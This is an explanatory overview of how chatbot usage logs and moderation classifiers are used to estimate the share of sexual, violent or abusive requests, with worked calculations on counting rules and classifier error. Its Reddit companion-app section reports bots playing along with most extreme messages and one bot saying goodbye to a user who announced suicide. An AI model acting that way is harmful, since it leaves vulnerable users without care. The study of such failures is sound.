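# What large-scale chatbot usage logs reveal about user demand for harmful interactions

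## What is a chatbot usage log, and what counts as a harmful request?

A chatbot usage log is a stored record of what real users typed to a chatbot and what it answered. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. People use them for schoolwork, code, letters, medical questions and companionship. Some people also ask them for sexual, violent, manipulative or abusive exchanges. Since 2023, researchers and companies have published or analysed several million conversations, which help show how often this happens. Surveys are a weak substitute because respondents underreport what embarrasses them, as Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bowling with ChatGPT*.

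A usage log is a collection of conversations, each made up of one or more turns. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. Conversations that researchers commission are not usage logs. For example, *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that for the HH-RLHF dataset, Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to AI assistants under set task conditions, so the text reflects the assignment as much as the person.

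### Five ways to see real conversations

Companies mostly keep their logs private because of privacy and competition concerns. Researchers have still found five ways to study real conversations, each covering a different set of people.

The largest public collections, among them WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, come from free gateways. A research team pays for access to a commercial model, or runs open models on its own machines, and offers a free chat page to visitors who agree to let the team release what they type. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two consent screens before the chat window, while for *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) obtained consent through the site's terms of use. Neither team asked visitors to open an account. The logs therefore contain the full text of what anonymous visitors typed, but don't show how registered customers of an ordinary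 product behave.

Those visitors are unusual. Zheng and colleagues describe theirs as mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracts people who want to say what they would avoid saying under a registered name. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people or conversations in a dataset are unlike those outside it. Karnam and colleagues worry that people who know others will read their chats may change their behaviour. If that makes them more restrained, it would lower the share of offensive requests while anonymity would raise it, and nobody can tell from a gateway's logs alone which effect is stronger.

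Shared links are another source. Most chatbots have a share button that copies a conversation to its own web address. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered these links for five chatbots through the Internet Archive. *sharetrawl*, a collection that was still growing in September 2026, extends that set with links from code repositories, forums and social media. Shared links show conversations as they ran in the real product, without a researcher watching, but they omit whatever users did not share. Yan and colleagues think users probably share exchanges they consider appropriate or valuable, while the *sharetrawl* documentation also lists funny and outrageous ones.

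Not everyone who used a share button meant to make their conversation public. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reported that links to shared Claude conversations, including erotica and work notes, had appeared in Google search results, although people typically use the button to send a conversation to one person or a small group.

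The companies hold far more text than any of these collections, and they use software to analyse it so that staff don't have to read private messages. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. A program then groups similar summaries, the model gives each group a title and description, and the system discards groups with too few accounts. Analysts see only the titles and descriptions. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also used automated tools to sort messages, and no researcher read them. These analyses show everyday use of a mass product, but outsiders cannot see the text to check how the software sorted it. Both studies exclude business customers, and a system that reports only groups will miss a single extreme case. Anthropic applies looser rules to safety investigations,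 in which a few authorised employees can trace results to accounts and read conversations flagged for breaking its policy.

Users can also donate their own chat histories. European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and Karnam and colleagues paid volunteers to request their ChatGPT archives and share them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly collected histories in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria through ChatGPT's export function. Donated logs show one person's use over months or years, mostly from before any researcher asked for it, but they omit people who refuse to donate and passages that donors remove.

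This gap is serious for this subject because people have the most reason to withhold embarrassing conversations. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studies Character.AI, a companion app, meaning a chatbot product built for friendship, romance or role-play rather than for tasks. Donors could delete sensitive passages before uploading their chats, and users with higher well-being were less likely to donate at all. In the earlier donation study that supplied participants for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), most people never provided a ChatGPT history.

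Leaks expose chats that users never chose to share. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a leak from Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A badly configured database left complete chat histories open to outsiders. An independent security researcher found it and extracted a sample, which included questions about suicide and about making drugs. Leaked chats show what people type when no consent screen or decision to share has filtered it, but they do not show how the exposed users compare with anyone else. Because those users never consented, other researchers cannot ethically republish the text to check it.

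### Offensive, forbidden, illegal, harmful

Research on these logs often reports a share of "toxic" messages. The term conflates four properties that a text can have separately.

Offensive content upsets or disgusts a reader, so what counts as offensive depends on who is reading. Forbidden content breaks the usage policy of the company that runs the chatbot. Anthropic's policy, for example, prohibits both sexually explicit writing and political campaigning. Tamkin and colleagues report that when Anthropic's staff reviewed Claude's traffic before the 2024 US elections, most of the election-related activity they removed consisted of general campaign tasks, though few readers would find a campaign leaflet offensive. Illegal content breaks the law of a particular country, sometimes because the text itself is unlawful and sometimes because of what a person does with it. Harmful content hurts someone,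 so a harmful request is one that would probably hurt the user, another person or the public if the chatbot fulfilled it.

Whether a request counts as harmful can depend on whether the test is a usage policy, a judgement of harm or a moderation classifier, which is a program that scores text for categories such as sexual content, violence or harassment. The table compares the results of all three for three invented requests. One user asks for an erotic story about two consenting adults, another wants help wording a threat to a real former partner, and a third, annoyed by a wrong answer, types an insult at the chatbot.

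| Invented request | Moderation classifier | Usage policy | Judgement of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erotic story about adults | Flags it as sexual | Forbidden at Anthropic; another company may allow it | Ordinarily hurts nobody |
| Threat to a former partner | Flags an open threat; may miss a veiled one | Forbidden almost everywhere | Would probably hurt the recipient |
| Insult typed at the chatbot | May flag it as harassment | Ordinarily allowed | Hurts no other person |

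The classifier labels requests by their wording. Zheng and colleagues tested models as moderators, using category descriptions in which harassment covers harassing language "towards any target", which includes a chatbot. If a log contained only these three requests, a classifier could label all three toxic, two would violate Anthropic's policy, and only one would count as harmful on a judgement of harm. All three counts would be correct. The law would probably also single out the threat, but in many countries the offence is sending it, which would happen after the log ends.

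### How a moderation classifier produces a flag

A moderation classifier learns from labelled examples. It gives each new message a score for each category, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means the classifier rates the message as more likely to belong in that category, not that the message could do more damage. A cut-off then turns each score into a yes or a no.

OpenAI's free moderation service, which several of the public datasets rely on, follows this pattern. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the current model accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes or no for each category, plus an overall flag. In a sample output from OpenAI, a text scores 0.95 for hate, 0.12 for violence, 0.08 for self-harm and 0.03 for sexual content. Only hate gets a yes, but the text is still flagged because OpenAI's overall flag is positive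 if any category is.

"Flagged" therefore means only that a moderation classifier has marked the text, not that anyone came to harm. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, treats the result as an input to the developer's own policy, under which the developer may filter the text, send it to a reviewer or take action against an account.

Researchers use different cut-offs for toxicity. Yan and colleagues, following Zhao and colleagues, counted a message as toxic when Detoxify, a freely available classifier, gave it a toxicity score above 0.1. The *sharetrawl* collection has several sets of labels, including turn-by-turn scores from a version of Detoxify with a cut-off of 0.5. A message that scores 0.3 would count as toxic only under the lower cut-off.

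The share of use flagged as harmful also depends on whether a study counts conversations or user turns. Zheng and colleagues treat a whole conversation as unsafe if the classifier flags any message in it, so a conversation with forty user turns, one of them explicit, counts as one flagged conversation. In a count of user turns, such as Zhao and colleagues report, the same conversation adds one flagged turn and thirty-nine clean ones.

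Classifiers also make plain mistakes. Anthropic's own, Tamkin and colleagues found, often flagged advice on résumés, programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Translations of sexually explicit text often slipped through. In a group of conversations that asked for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, the classifiers flagged 60 per cent. (The yardstick here was another language model's rating of how concerning each conversation looked, so part of the discrepancy may lie in the yardstick.)

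Two classifiers can agree that most of a log is clean but disagree about much of the rest. Zhao and colleagues ran Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service over WildChat, and both flagged only about 36 per cent of the user turns that at least one had flagged. The researchers manually checked turns that only one classifier had flagged and judged most of them toxic. This suggests that the classifiers disagree mainly because they miss toxic turns. A share based on one classifier is therefore more likely to understate offensive text than to overstate it, and it is weak evidence of how many requests are harmful.

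More recent work uses general-purpose language models as judges. For the whole-conversation labels in *sharetrawl*, a cheap model reads each conversation in full and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, which scores them from 0 to 100. Conversations that score 50 or more are flagged. The categories include misinformation, deception and defamation, none of which is a separate category in OpenAI's list, so a conversation can be flagged for something that OpenAI's service was not built to detect. According to the documentation, these labels are model judgements and should not be treated as the truth.

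### Why a request is not proof of intention

A user who asks for a threatening message may intend to send it, but could also be a novelist, a researcher on domestic abuse, a teenager entertaining friends, or an engineer testing whether the chatbot refuses. Tamkin and colleagues found that LMSYS-Chat-1M stood out from the other datasets they compared for conversations that explicitly test a model's capabilities and limits, which fits an audience of hobbyists. They concede that their system cannot definitively establish what a user intends and has no information about what happens after the conversation. Someone with a bad purpose can also ask in innocent terms or split the task between several chatbots.

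The number of requests in a log is not a reliable measure of how many people made them. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted in bulk, and Tamkin and colleagues traced a large group of sexually explicit role-plays to coordinated accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt.

A usage log can show demand, meaning what users of a service asked for and how often. For many purposes, that is the useful fact. A chatbot has to answer or refuse without knowing the user's motive, so the company that designs it has to plan for the request as it arrives. Motive still matters for estimating how many users are dangerous, but logs help very little with that estimate.

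### How ratings shape the next model

Logs are also used as training data. Zhao and colleagues explain that a model usually learns first from a very large body of general text, then from a smaller, chosen set of examples in a stage called fine-tuning, and often then goes through preference training. In preference training, people rate a chatbot's answers or pick the better of two. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these judgments to predict how people would rate new answers. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score predicts raters' approval, so unless the raters consider harm, the procedure does not measure how an answer affected the user or anyone else.

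## What share of requests in the public logs is flagged?

Moderation classifiers flag between about 3 and 10 per cent of user turns in the public logs, and between 5 per cent and almost a third of conversations. Much of that variation comes from how researchers count and which classifier they use.

One small collection, *ToxicChat*, has human labels to compare with the automatic ones. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled conversations from the Vicuna demo, one of the two chat pages behind LMSYS-Chat-1M, and four researchers judged the opening messages. To save labour, they treated the messages that scored lowest on Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, as non-toxic without reviewing them. In a trial on 720 messages, this would have missed one in 48 toxic messages.

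| Log | Period | Size | Unit counted | Flagged by | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | April 2023 | 10,166 messages | Opening user message, English | People, after an automatic filter | 7.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 conversations | Conversation, either side | OpenAI's classifier | 5.4% (54,427) |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | As above | User turn | OpenAI's classifier, rerun later | 3.08% |
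| WildChat, first release | April 2023 to May 2024 | 1,039,785 conversations | User turn | OpenAI's classifier | 6.05% |
| WildChat, first release | April 2023 to May 2024 | As above | User turn | OpenAI's or Detoxify | 10.46% |
| WildChat, enlarged | 2023 to July 2025 | 4,743,336 conversations | Conversation, either side | OpenAI's or Detoxify | 32.5% |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 conversations | User turn | OpenAI's classifier | 2.9% |
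| *sharetrawl* | To September 2026 | 243,997 conversations | Whole conversation | Two language models | 6.15% (14,998) |

Only rows that share a unit and a tool are comparable. Three logs have a figure for user turns under OpenAI's classifier, and Yan and colleagues set them side by side: 2.9 per cent in ShareChat, 3.08 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05 in WildChat. On that yardstick WildChat's visitors typed flagged text about twice as often as the people in the other two. Restricting LMSYS-Chat-1M to English raises its figure a little, to 3.65 per cent, as Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) found in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*

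The gateway logs are also old. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers the summer of 2023, and even the enlarged WildChat stops in July 2025. A newer source is *compar:IA* (2026), a French government site where visitors compare chatbots. It publishes their conversations, votes and reactions. Researchers could run the same classifiers on these conversations to measure the share of French-language requests that is flagged.

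### Why a third of the enlarged WildChat disappeared

In August 2025 the WildChat team updated a much larger collection, which it offers in two versions. The full version holds 4,743,336 conversations. The version for general use, labelled non-toxic, holds 3,199,860. The difference is 1,543,476 conversations, or 32.5 per cent. (The full version already leaves out 60,854 conversations that OpenAI's classifier had marked as sexual content involving minors. With those included, the share is 33.4 per cent of everything collected.)

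This is about three times the 10.46 per cent of the first release, but it doesn't establish that demand tripled in two years, because the counting rule changed. According to the dataset card of *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, a conversation counts as toxic if either OpenAI's classifier or Detoxify flags any message in it, including the chatbot's own.

ShareChat shows how much the counting rule can change the flagged share. Yan and colleagues counted the same text in several ways, using the same OpenAI classifier. It flagged 2.9 per cent of user turns, but 6.8 per cent of conversations contained at least one flagged user turn, and 9.4 per cent contained a flagged message from either side.

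The flagged share is higher for conversations than for user turns because a single flagged turn is enough to flag a conversation. If every user turn had the same independent chance p of a flag, a conversation of k turns would contain at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2.9 per cent and ShareChat's average of 4.62 turns, that gives 12.7 per cent. The real figure is lower because flagged turns cluster in the same conversations, and because at least half of ShareChat's conversations have only one or two turns. The rise is also smaller when conversations are shorter. In the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, where conversations average 1.9 turns, Zeng and colleagues used both OpenAI's classifier and a word list for hostility. One or both flagged 4.96 per cent of user turns and 6.82 per cent of conversations.

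Counting whole conversations, including replies, instead of user turns multiplies the flagged share by about 1.8 in LMSYS-Chat-1M (from 3.08 to 5.4 per cent) and by about 3.2 in ShareChat (from 2.9 to 9.4 per cent). Applying those factors to WildChat's 10.46 per cent gives a rough estimate of 18 to 34 per cent. The lower part of that range is more plausible because conversations in the first WildChat release averaged about two and a half turns, closer to LMSYS-Chat-1M than to ShareChat. The new counting rule therefore explains a large part of the jump, but probably not all of it. The rest would have to come from different traffic in the later months or from changes to OpenAI's classifier.

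Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end of the period. Large numbers of prompts shared identical templates for jobs such as translation or picking out names in a text, which suggests that programs were using the free page to avoid paying for a service. For this reason, they limited their main analysis to conversations before September 2024. However, they worked with the non-toxic version, so their results do not show how much of the third removed as toxic came from scripts. A script that translated an erotic novel in small pieces could add thousands of flagged conversations from only one user. Until someone separates scripted conversations from human ones, the 32.5 per cent flagged by the filter is a poor estimate of human demand.

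Repetition affects the older logs too. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) started from the 777,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and removed those whose opening message began or ended with the same 25 characters as another's, which left 295,000. In WildChat, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found a single template in as many as 81,196 conversations. Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4 per cent of the turns flagged by at least one of their two detectors were exact copies of an earlier flagged turn. Duplicates inflate both the flagged and the unflagged counts, so removing them could raise or lower the overall flagged share.

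### How much depends on the classifier

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of truly toxic messages that it flags. Together with the true share, they determine what the classifier will report:

reported share = true share × recall ÷ precision

People labelled 7.18 per cent of the opening messages in ToxicChat toxic. On this dataset, Lin and colleagues measured a precision of 84.3 per cent and a recall of 11.7 per cent for OpenAI's classifier, so most of its flags were right but it missed almost nine toxic messages in ten. If the half of the data they used for testing had the same toxic share as the whole, the classifier would have flagged about 1 per cent of messages, and Perspective, with a recall of 2.7 per cent, would have flagged 0.2 per cent. HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, had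 a recall of 77.3 per cent but a precision of only 6.3 per cent. On the same assumption, it would have flagged about 88 per cent of messages, and these were no more likely to be toxic than messages picked at random.

Lin and colleagues attribute these failures to training data. Earlier toxicity research mostly used social media, where people state their views directly. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and a polite request to rank races by intelligence contains no rude words. The recall of 0.117 comes from one demo and from OpenAI's classifier as it stood in 2023, so dividing today's flagged shares by it would not give a reliable "true" rate. The low recall does support the warning from Zheng and colleagues that LMSYS-Chat-1M probably contains more harmful content than the 5 per cent of conversations flagged.

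The share flagged also depends on the cut-off. In ShareChat, Detoxify at a cut-off of 0.1 flagged 4.1 per cent of user turns and 1.6 per cent of replies, or about 2.9 per cent of all messages. In *sharetrawl*, a version of Detoxify at 0.5 flagged 1.69 per cent of everything it scored. Raising a cut-off can only remove flags, so the higher cut-off must explain some of the gap. It is unclear how much, because the two projects used different versions of Detoxify on different conversations, and Yan and colleagues scored only the languages their version supports.

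A cleaner comparison comes from *sharetrawl*, where two classifiers scored the same 1,985,426 messages. Detoxify flagged 1.69 per cent of them. Llama Guard 3, a free safety classifier from Meta, flagged 4.80 per cent, nearly three times as many, even though the maintainers set its cut-off at a strict 0.9.

The side of the conversation that is flagged more often can depend on the classifier. In ShareChat, Detoxify flagged user turns two and a half times as often as chatbot replies. OpenAI's classifier flagged slightly more of the replies (3.2 per cent) than of the user turns (2.9 per cent). Yan and colleagues suspect that the two tools are calibrated differently for users' and assistants' writing styles.

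The headline flagged share for *sharetrawl*, 6.15 per cent, comes from two-stage labelling by language models. The maintainers set a very low threshold for passing the first stage, a score of 5. To estimate how many conversations that stage wrongly rejected, they ran the stronger model on 2,000 of the rejected conversations, and it flagged one. At that rate, the first stage missed about 76 of the 151,783 conversations it rejected, or 429 at the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. Including the missed conversations would raise the flagged share to 6.18 per cent, or to 6.32 per cent at the upper end.

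This is more checking than most public logs get, but it tests one model against another, so it will not reveal the kinds of conversation that the stronger model misjudges. Of the 14,998 flagged conversations that make up the 6.15 per cent, 12,564 are labelled as misinformation. Many of those may involve a false claim but no request for anything sexual, violent or abusive.

### Estimating what two classifiers both missed

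The overlap between two classifiers can help to estimate how much they miss. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and fish again. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the larger the estimated population. Here, each catch is the set of user turns that one classifier flagged.

In the first WildChat release, Detoxify flagged 8.12 per cent of user turns, OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05 per cent, and both flagged 3.73 per cent. Call the true toxic share T, and suppose that Detoxify catches a fraction a of it and OpenAI's classifier a fraction b. Then:

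- T × a = 8.12
- T × b = 6.05
- T × a × b = 3.73, if the two classifiers catch turns independently

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third leaves T:

T = 8.12 × 6.05 ÷ 3.73 ≈ 13.2 per cent

On this estimate, Detoxify flags 62 per cent of toxic turns and OpenAI's classifier flags 46 per cent. About 2.7 per cent of all user turns would be toxic but missed by both.

The method assumes that the classifiers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely. Both detect crude words more easily than polite requests, so they tend to catch and miss the same turns. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The ToxicChat result suggests that this error could be serious. OpenAI's classifier caught only 11.7 per cent of the messages that people judged toxic in that dataset, far below the 46 per cent that the overlap implies, although the messages came from a different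 log.

The estimate also assumes that every flag is correct. A false flag usually comes from one classifier alone, so it raises that classifier's share (8.12 or 6.05 per cent) without raising the share flagged by both (3.73 per cent), and the estimate comes out too high. If a fifth of the turns flagged by only one classifier were harmless, removing them would lower the estimate to 10.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues checked such turns by hand and judged most of them toxic, which is consistent with a fifth being harmless.

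Nobody can tell which of these two errors is larger without a hand-labelled random sample of WildChat, so the true share could be well above or below 13.2 per cent.

### Correcting a share when people have checked the labels

A sample labelled by people gives a more direct correction. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildStories, a collection of 275,635 requests for stories from the English part of the enlarged WildChat. A language model labelled 43.5 per cent of these prompts explicit, a category that covers sexual, fetish and body-humour content. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 prompts without seeing the model's labels, and a third settled their disagreements. Against these human labels, the model had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.97.

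Take 1,000 story prompts. The model labels 435 of them explicit, and about 392 of those labels are right. These 392 make up 97 per cent of the prompts that really are explicit, so the full number is 392 ÷ 0.97, or about 404. In one line:

0.435 × 0.90 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.40

The corrected share is about 40 per cent. It falls because the model wrongly labelled more prompts than it missed.

A hundred prompts is a small sample for this correction. If the model labelled about 43 of them explicit, a precision of 0.90 means it was wrong about roughly four. A true precision of 0.80 would put the share at 36 per cent, and 0.96 would put it at 43 per cent. The researchers also took no more than one prompt from any internet address, which kept a single prolific writer from dominating the check. But the 43.5 per cent counts every prompt, and prolific writers supply many of them. The typical address contributed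 two story prompts, while the average was 19. If the model judges prolific writers' prompts more or less accurately than other people's, the correction will be off.

The denominator is also inexact, because a different model picked out the story prompts, and the researchers found that only 78 per cent of its picks were requests for stories. The 40 per cent is therefore a share of the prompts that a model classified as story requests, which made up about a ninth of the English prompts examined. Across WildChat as a whole, Deshmukh and colleagues put the explicit share at 8.5 per cent. The same correction cannot simply be applied to that figure, because precision depends on how common explicit prompts are. Where they are rarer, there is more innocent text to mislabel for each real case.

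### What the filters leave in and take out

Because classifiers miss so much, a release labelled "non-toxic" still contains plenty of toxic content. Deshmukh and colleagues found many erotic and explicit prompts in WildChat's non-toxic subset. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), which used the enlarged non-toxic release to build programs that imitate users, had to filter out toxic strings again. It also deleted every conversation that named any of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, to remove the output of one prolific user.

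The filter also removes harmless conversations. A single false flag excludes a whole conversation from the non-toxic release, so longer conversations are more likely to be removed by mistake. People who train or test models on the filtered version therefore lose some ordinary long conversations and still get some explicit short ones.

Other researchers remove this material before their analysis. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines how often a chatbot fails someone who never complains. Potts and Sudhof excluded conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable before drawing their sample of 100,000 from WildChat. That is reasonable for their question, but their failure rates don't cover explicit requests. A study built on WildChat can therefore report very little sexual content because the researchers removed it first.

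## Why do the shares differ so much from one service to another?

Company studies report shares of intimate and role-play use far below the flagged shares in the public logs. Games and role-play made up 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's 2025 study. By contrast, 26.78 per cent of the companion-app dialogues posted on Reddit contained extreme sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm content. Some of this gap reflects real differences in use, since people go to a companion app for romance and to a search tool for facts. Much of the rest comes from selection bias and the categories researchers chose.

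### What the company studies counted

The 0.4 per cent comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). They drew a random sample of messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and used a language model to sort them by topic. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, puts the sample at 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, all by logged-in adults. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages.

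The study had no category for sexual, violent or otherwise harmful requests. *openai-classifier-prompts* (cipherself, 2025) reproduces the researchers' instructions to the model, including all 24 topic labels. The model had to identify which capability the user wanted, so a message's label depends on the kind of task. An erotic story would normally count as fiction, a threat that needs polishing as editing, and a question about poisons as specific information. The examples under games and role-play include a user who wants an AI girlfriend and another who wants to talk to a Klingon. The 0.4 per cent for this category can't serve as an estimate of sexual demand, because it mixes romance with harmless games and omits most erotic writing.

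Results differ when the topic list includes erotica. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) sorted part of WildChat by topic and counted 8,304 cases of erotic and sensual narratives, more than the 6,470 for world-building and adventure stories.

Anthropic did have a category for sexual role-play. Its researchers took 4,459,238 random conversations from two weeks of April 2025 on Claude's free and Pro plans. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), they first removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, including non-interactive stories. A language model then identified conversations that were counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic role-play or sexual role-play. Anthropic's main report put these categories together at 2.9 per cent of conversations, and romantic or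 sexual role-play at under 0.1 per cent. The count therefore left out requests for finished erotic stories, even though it included users who acted out the same scenes with Claude. Explicit story requests are common on WildChat, so the two logs are not comparable on this point.

Labelling errors also matter more when a category is rare. In a check on 100 conversations, Claude's labels for the type of conversation matched human labels 84.3 per cent of the time. Mislabelling one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as romantic or sexual role-play would by itself produce a share of 0.05 per cent.

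OpenAI has since turned its study into a regular series. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and breaks them down by topic, by work or private use, and by the kind of help wanted, but not by harm.

### Why 15 per cent of chats can seek life advice

On 29 November 2026 the New York Times reported a much higher figure for personal use. According to an internal OpenAI document, about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice. An OpenAI employee gave the newspaper the document, and the company did not release it (Faisal, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, 2026). Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) reports that nearly half of these chats concern relationships. That is roughly 7 per cent of all chats, more than three times the 1.9 per cent in the 2025 study.

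Differences in labelling probably explain much of the variation. Chatterji and colleagues allowed only one topic per message. Suppose a woman going through a divorce sends ten messages in one chat. Three describe how she feels, four ask for help wording messages to her husband, and three ask about the law. Under the 2025 labels, only the three about her feelings would count as relationships and personal reflection. The four about wording would count as personal writing, and the three about the law as specific information. Someone labelling the whole chat would call it life advice.

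Real conversations do mix feelings and tasks in this way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 donated conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for a separate study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*. One of the researchers read 400 conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves. Nearly all also contained a request for information, advice or a task, and the request was usually about the personal details.

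The samples' dates may also matter. The 2025 sample ended in June. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared 449 users' first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart, and found that the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose by 13.7 percentage points. Their participants did paid online micro-work, so the rise may be larger or smaller among other users, but it fits a pattern in which people share more of their lives with a chatbot as they get used to it.

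OpenAI has not published its definition of life advice, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the gap each of these causes explains. The 15 per cent is also not a share of harmful requests, since asking how to end a relationship, for example, hurts nobody. Faisal reports that OpenAI's own researchers are concerned that the chatbot's relationship advice can inflame emotions, which is a problem with the answers rather than with what users ask.

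### Companion chats that people posted on Reddit

The highest figure comes from a very different kind of log, made up of chat screenshots that people posted on Reddit. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected 39,554 of these screenshots from 2022 and 2023 posts in forums about companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. A vision model converted the screenshots to text with about 90 per cent accuracy, and OpenAI's moderation classifier then scored the text. It gave 26.78 per cent of the dialogues a score above 0.5 for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm.

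People choose which screenshots to post, and a typical one shows only five message bubbles. Chu and colleagues warn that their collection over-represents extreme exchanges. A short calculation shows how strong that effect could be. If an extreme dialogue is r times as likely to reach Reddit as an ordinary one, then:

odds of extreme content in the sample = true odds × r

The Reddit share of 26.78 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.366. If the true share on these apps were 10 per cent (odds of 0.111), an r of 3.3 would produce the Reddit figure. If the true share were 5 per cent, r would have to be about 7. Both values of r are plausible on forums where humour and entertainment were the largest theme in replies to posts with flagged chatbot messages.

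Chu and colleagues also found that the bots played along with roughly 60 to 70 per cent of extreme sexual and violent messages and about 45 per cent of extreme harassing ones. The bots refused or deflected fewer than 10 per cent, except for self-harm messages, where they politely refused about 12 per cent and gave incoherent replies or none to about 27 per cent. These percentages are rough because GPT-4.1 sorted the replies, and its labels matched human labels only 61.3 per cent of the time.

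Role-play apps are also designed to play along. In the paper's example of violence, a user tells the bot that he has murdered its whole family, and the bot calls him a monster. A classifier is right to flag this exchange as violent, even though it is fiction. In the far more serious self-harm example, a user writes that he will try to end his life that night, and the bot says goodbye.

The paper's counts are less one-sided than its conclusion that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges. At the first message position in a screenshot, 674 users and 383 bots crossed the threshold for sexual content for the first time. For violence, the counts were 662 users and 623 bots. At the second position, bots outnumbered users for sexual content, violence and harassment. Also, a screenshot taken from the middle of a chat can't show who started the harmful exchange.

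### Conversations, messages or tokens

Role-play also looks very large in data from OpenRouter, which passes requests from apps and developers to hundreds of models. OpenRouter reported in December 2025 that role-play made up more than half of the traffic to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It measured traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

Counting tokens gives long sessions enormous weight. A model reached through such a service normally keeps no memory between calls, so the app resends the conversation so far with each new message. If every turn adds t tokens, a conversation of k turns uses t × k(k + 1) ÷ 2 tokens in total. Take 1,000 conversations, of which 10 are role-plays of 100 turns and 990 are ordinary chats of three turns:

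| Unit counted | Role-play | Ordinary chats | Role-play share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Turns | 1,000 | 2,970 | 25% |
| Tokens | 50,500t | 5,940t | 89% |

Real apps often cut or summarise old messages, which makes the effect smaller. The example still shows how role-play could account for most tokens even if only a few conversations involve it.

According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, its 2025 study picked conversations at random and then one message from each, so a session of 200 messages counted no more than a session of two. Signals gives every message an equal chance of being selected, and OpenAI acknowledges that this difference in sampling changes some of the shares.

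### Who ends up in each log

Anonymity may be necessary for some requests, but it can't by itself explain WildChat's high flagged share. It is the usual explanation, and the one Zhao and colleagues suspected. But the site behind LMSYS-Chat-1M didn't require an account either, and its flagged share of user turns is about half of WildChat's.

Free access has a similar weakness as an explanation, because ChatGPT also has a free plan. WildChat did offer something extra: about 24 per cent of the conversations in its first release used the GPT-4 family, which ChatGPT users mostly had to pay for at the time. That was attractive to anyone who wanted a lot of text, including the prolific story writers and the people running scripts. Figures from Karnam and colleagues show how unusual the resulting mix is. The enlarged WildChat averages 1.8 conversations per user, while 300 of its power users average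 418. The 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories average 461, though the researchers recruited only people with at least 100 conversations. WildChat therefore combines a huge number of brief visits with a few people who used it as a daily tool. (It identifies users partly by internet address, so one person may appear several times.)

People's choices about which chats to share can raise or lower the proportion that is flagged. ShareChat's low proportion is consistent with users keeping embarrassing chats to themselves. The Reddit screenshots come from people who wanted to amuse or shock a forum, which can raise the proportion. Yan and colleagues treat neither their own log nor WildChat as ground truth, and suggest reading the two together because their biases differ.

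Strict rules may also push users to other services. Someone whose requests Claude keeps refusing may try a companion app or an open-weight model instead. The OpenRouter figures are consistent with this, but also with companion-app developers choosing open-weight models because they are cheap. Researchers would have to follow the same people across several services to separate the two explanations, and none of these logs allows that. If users do move, a low share at a strict company partly reflects its policy, and their requests appear in another company's log.

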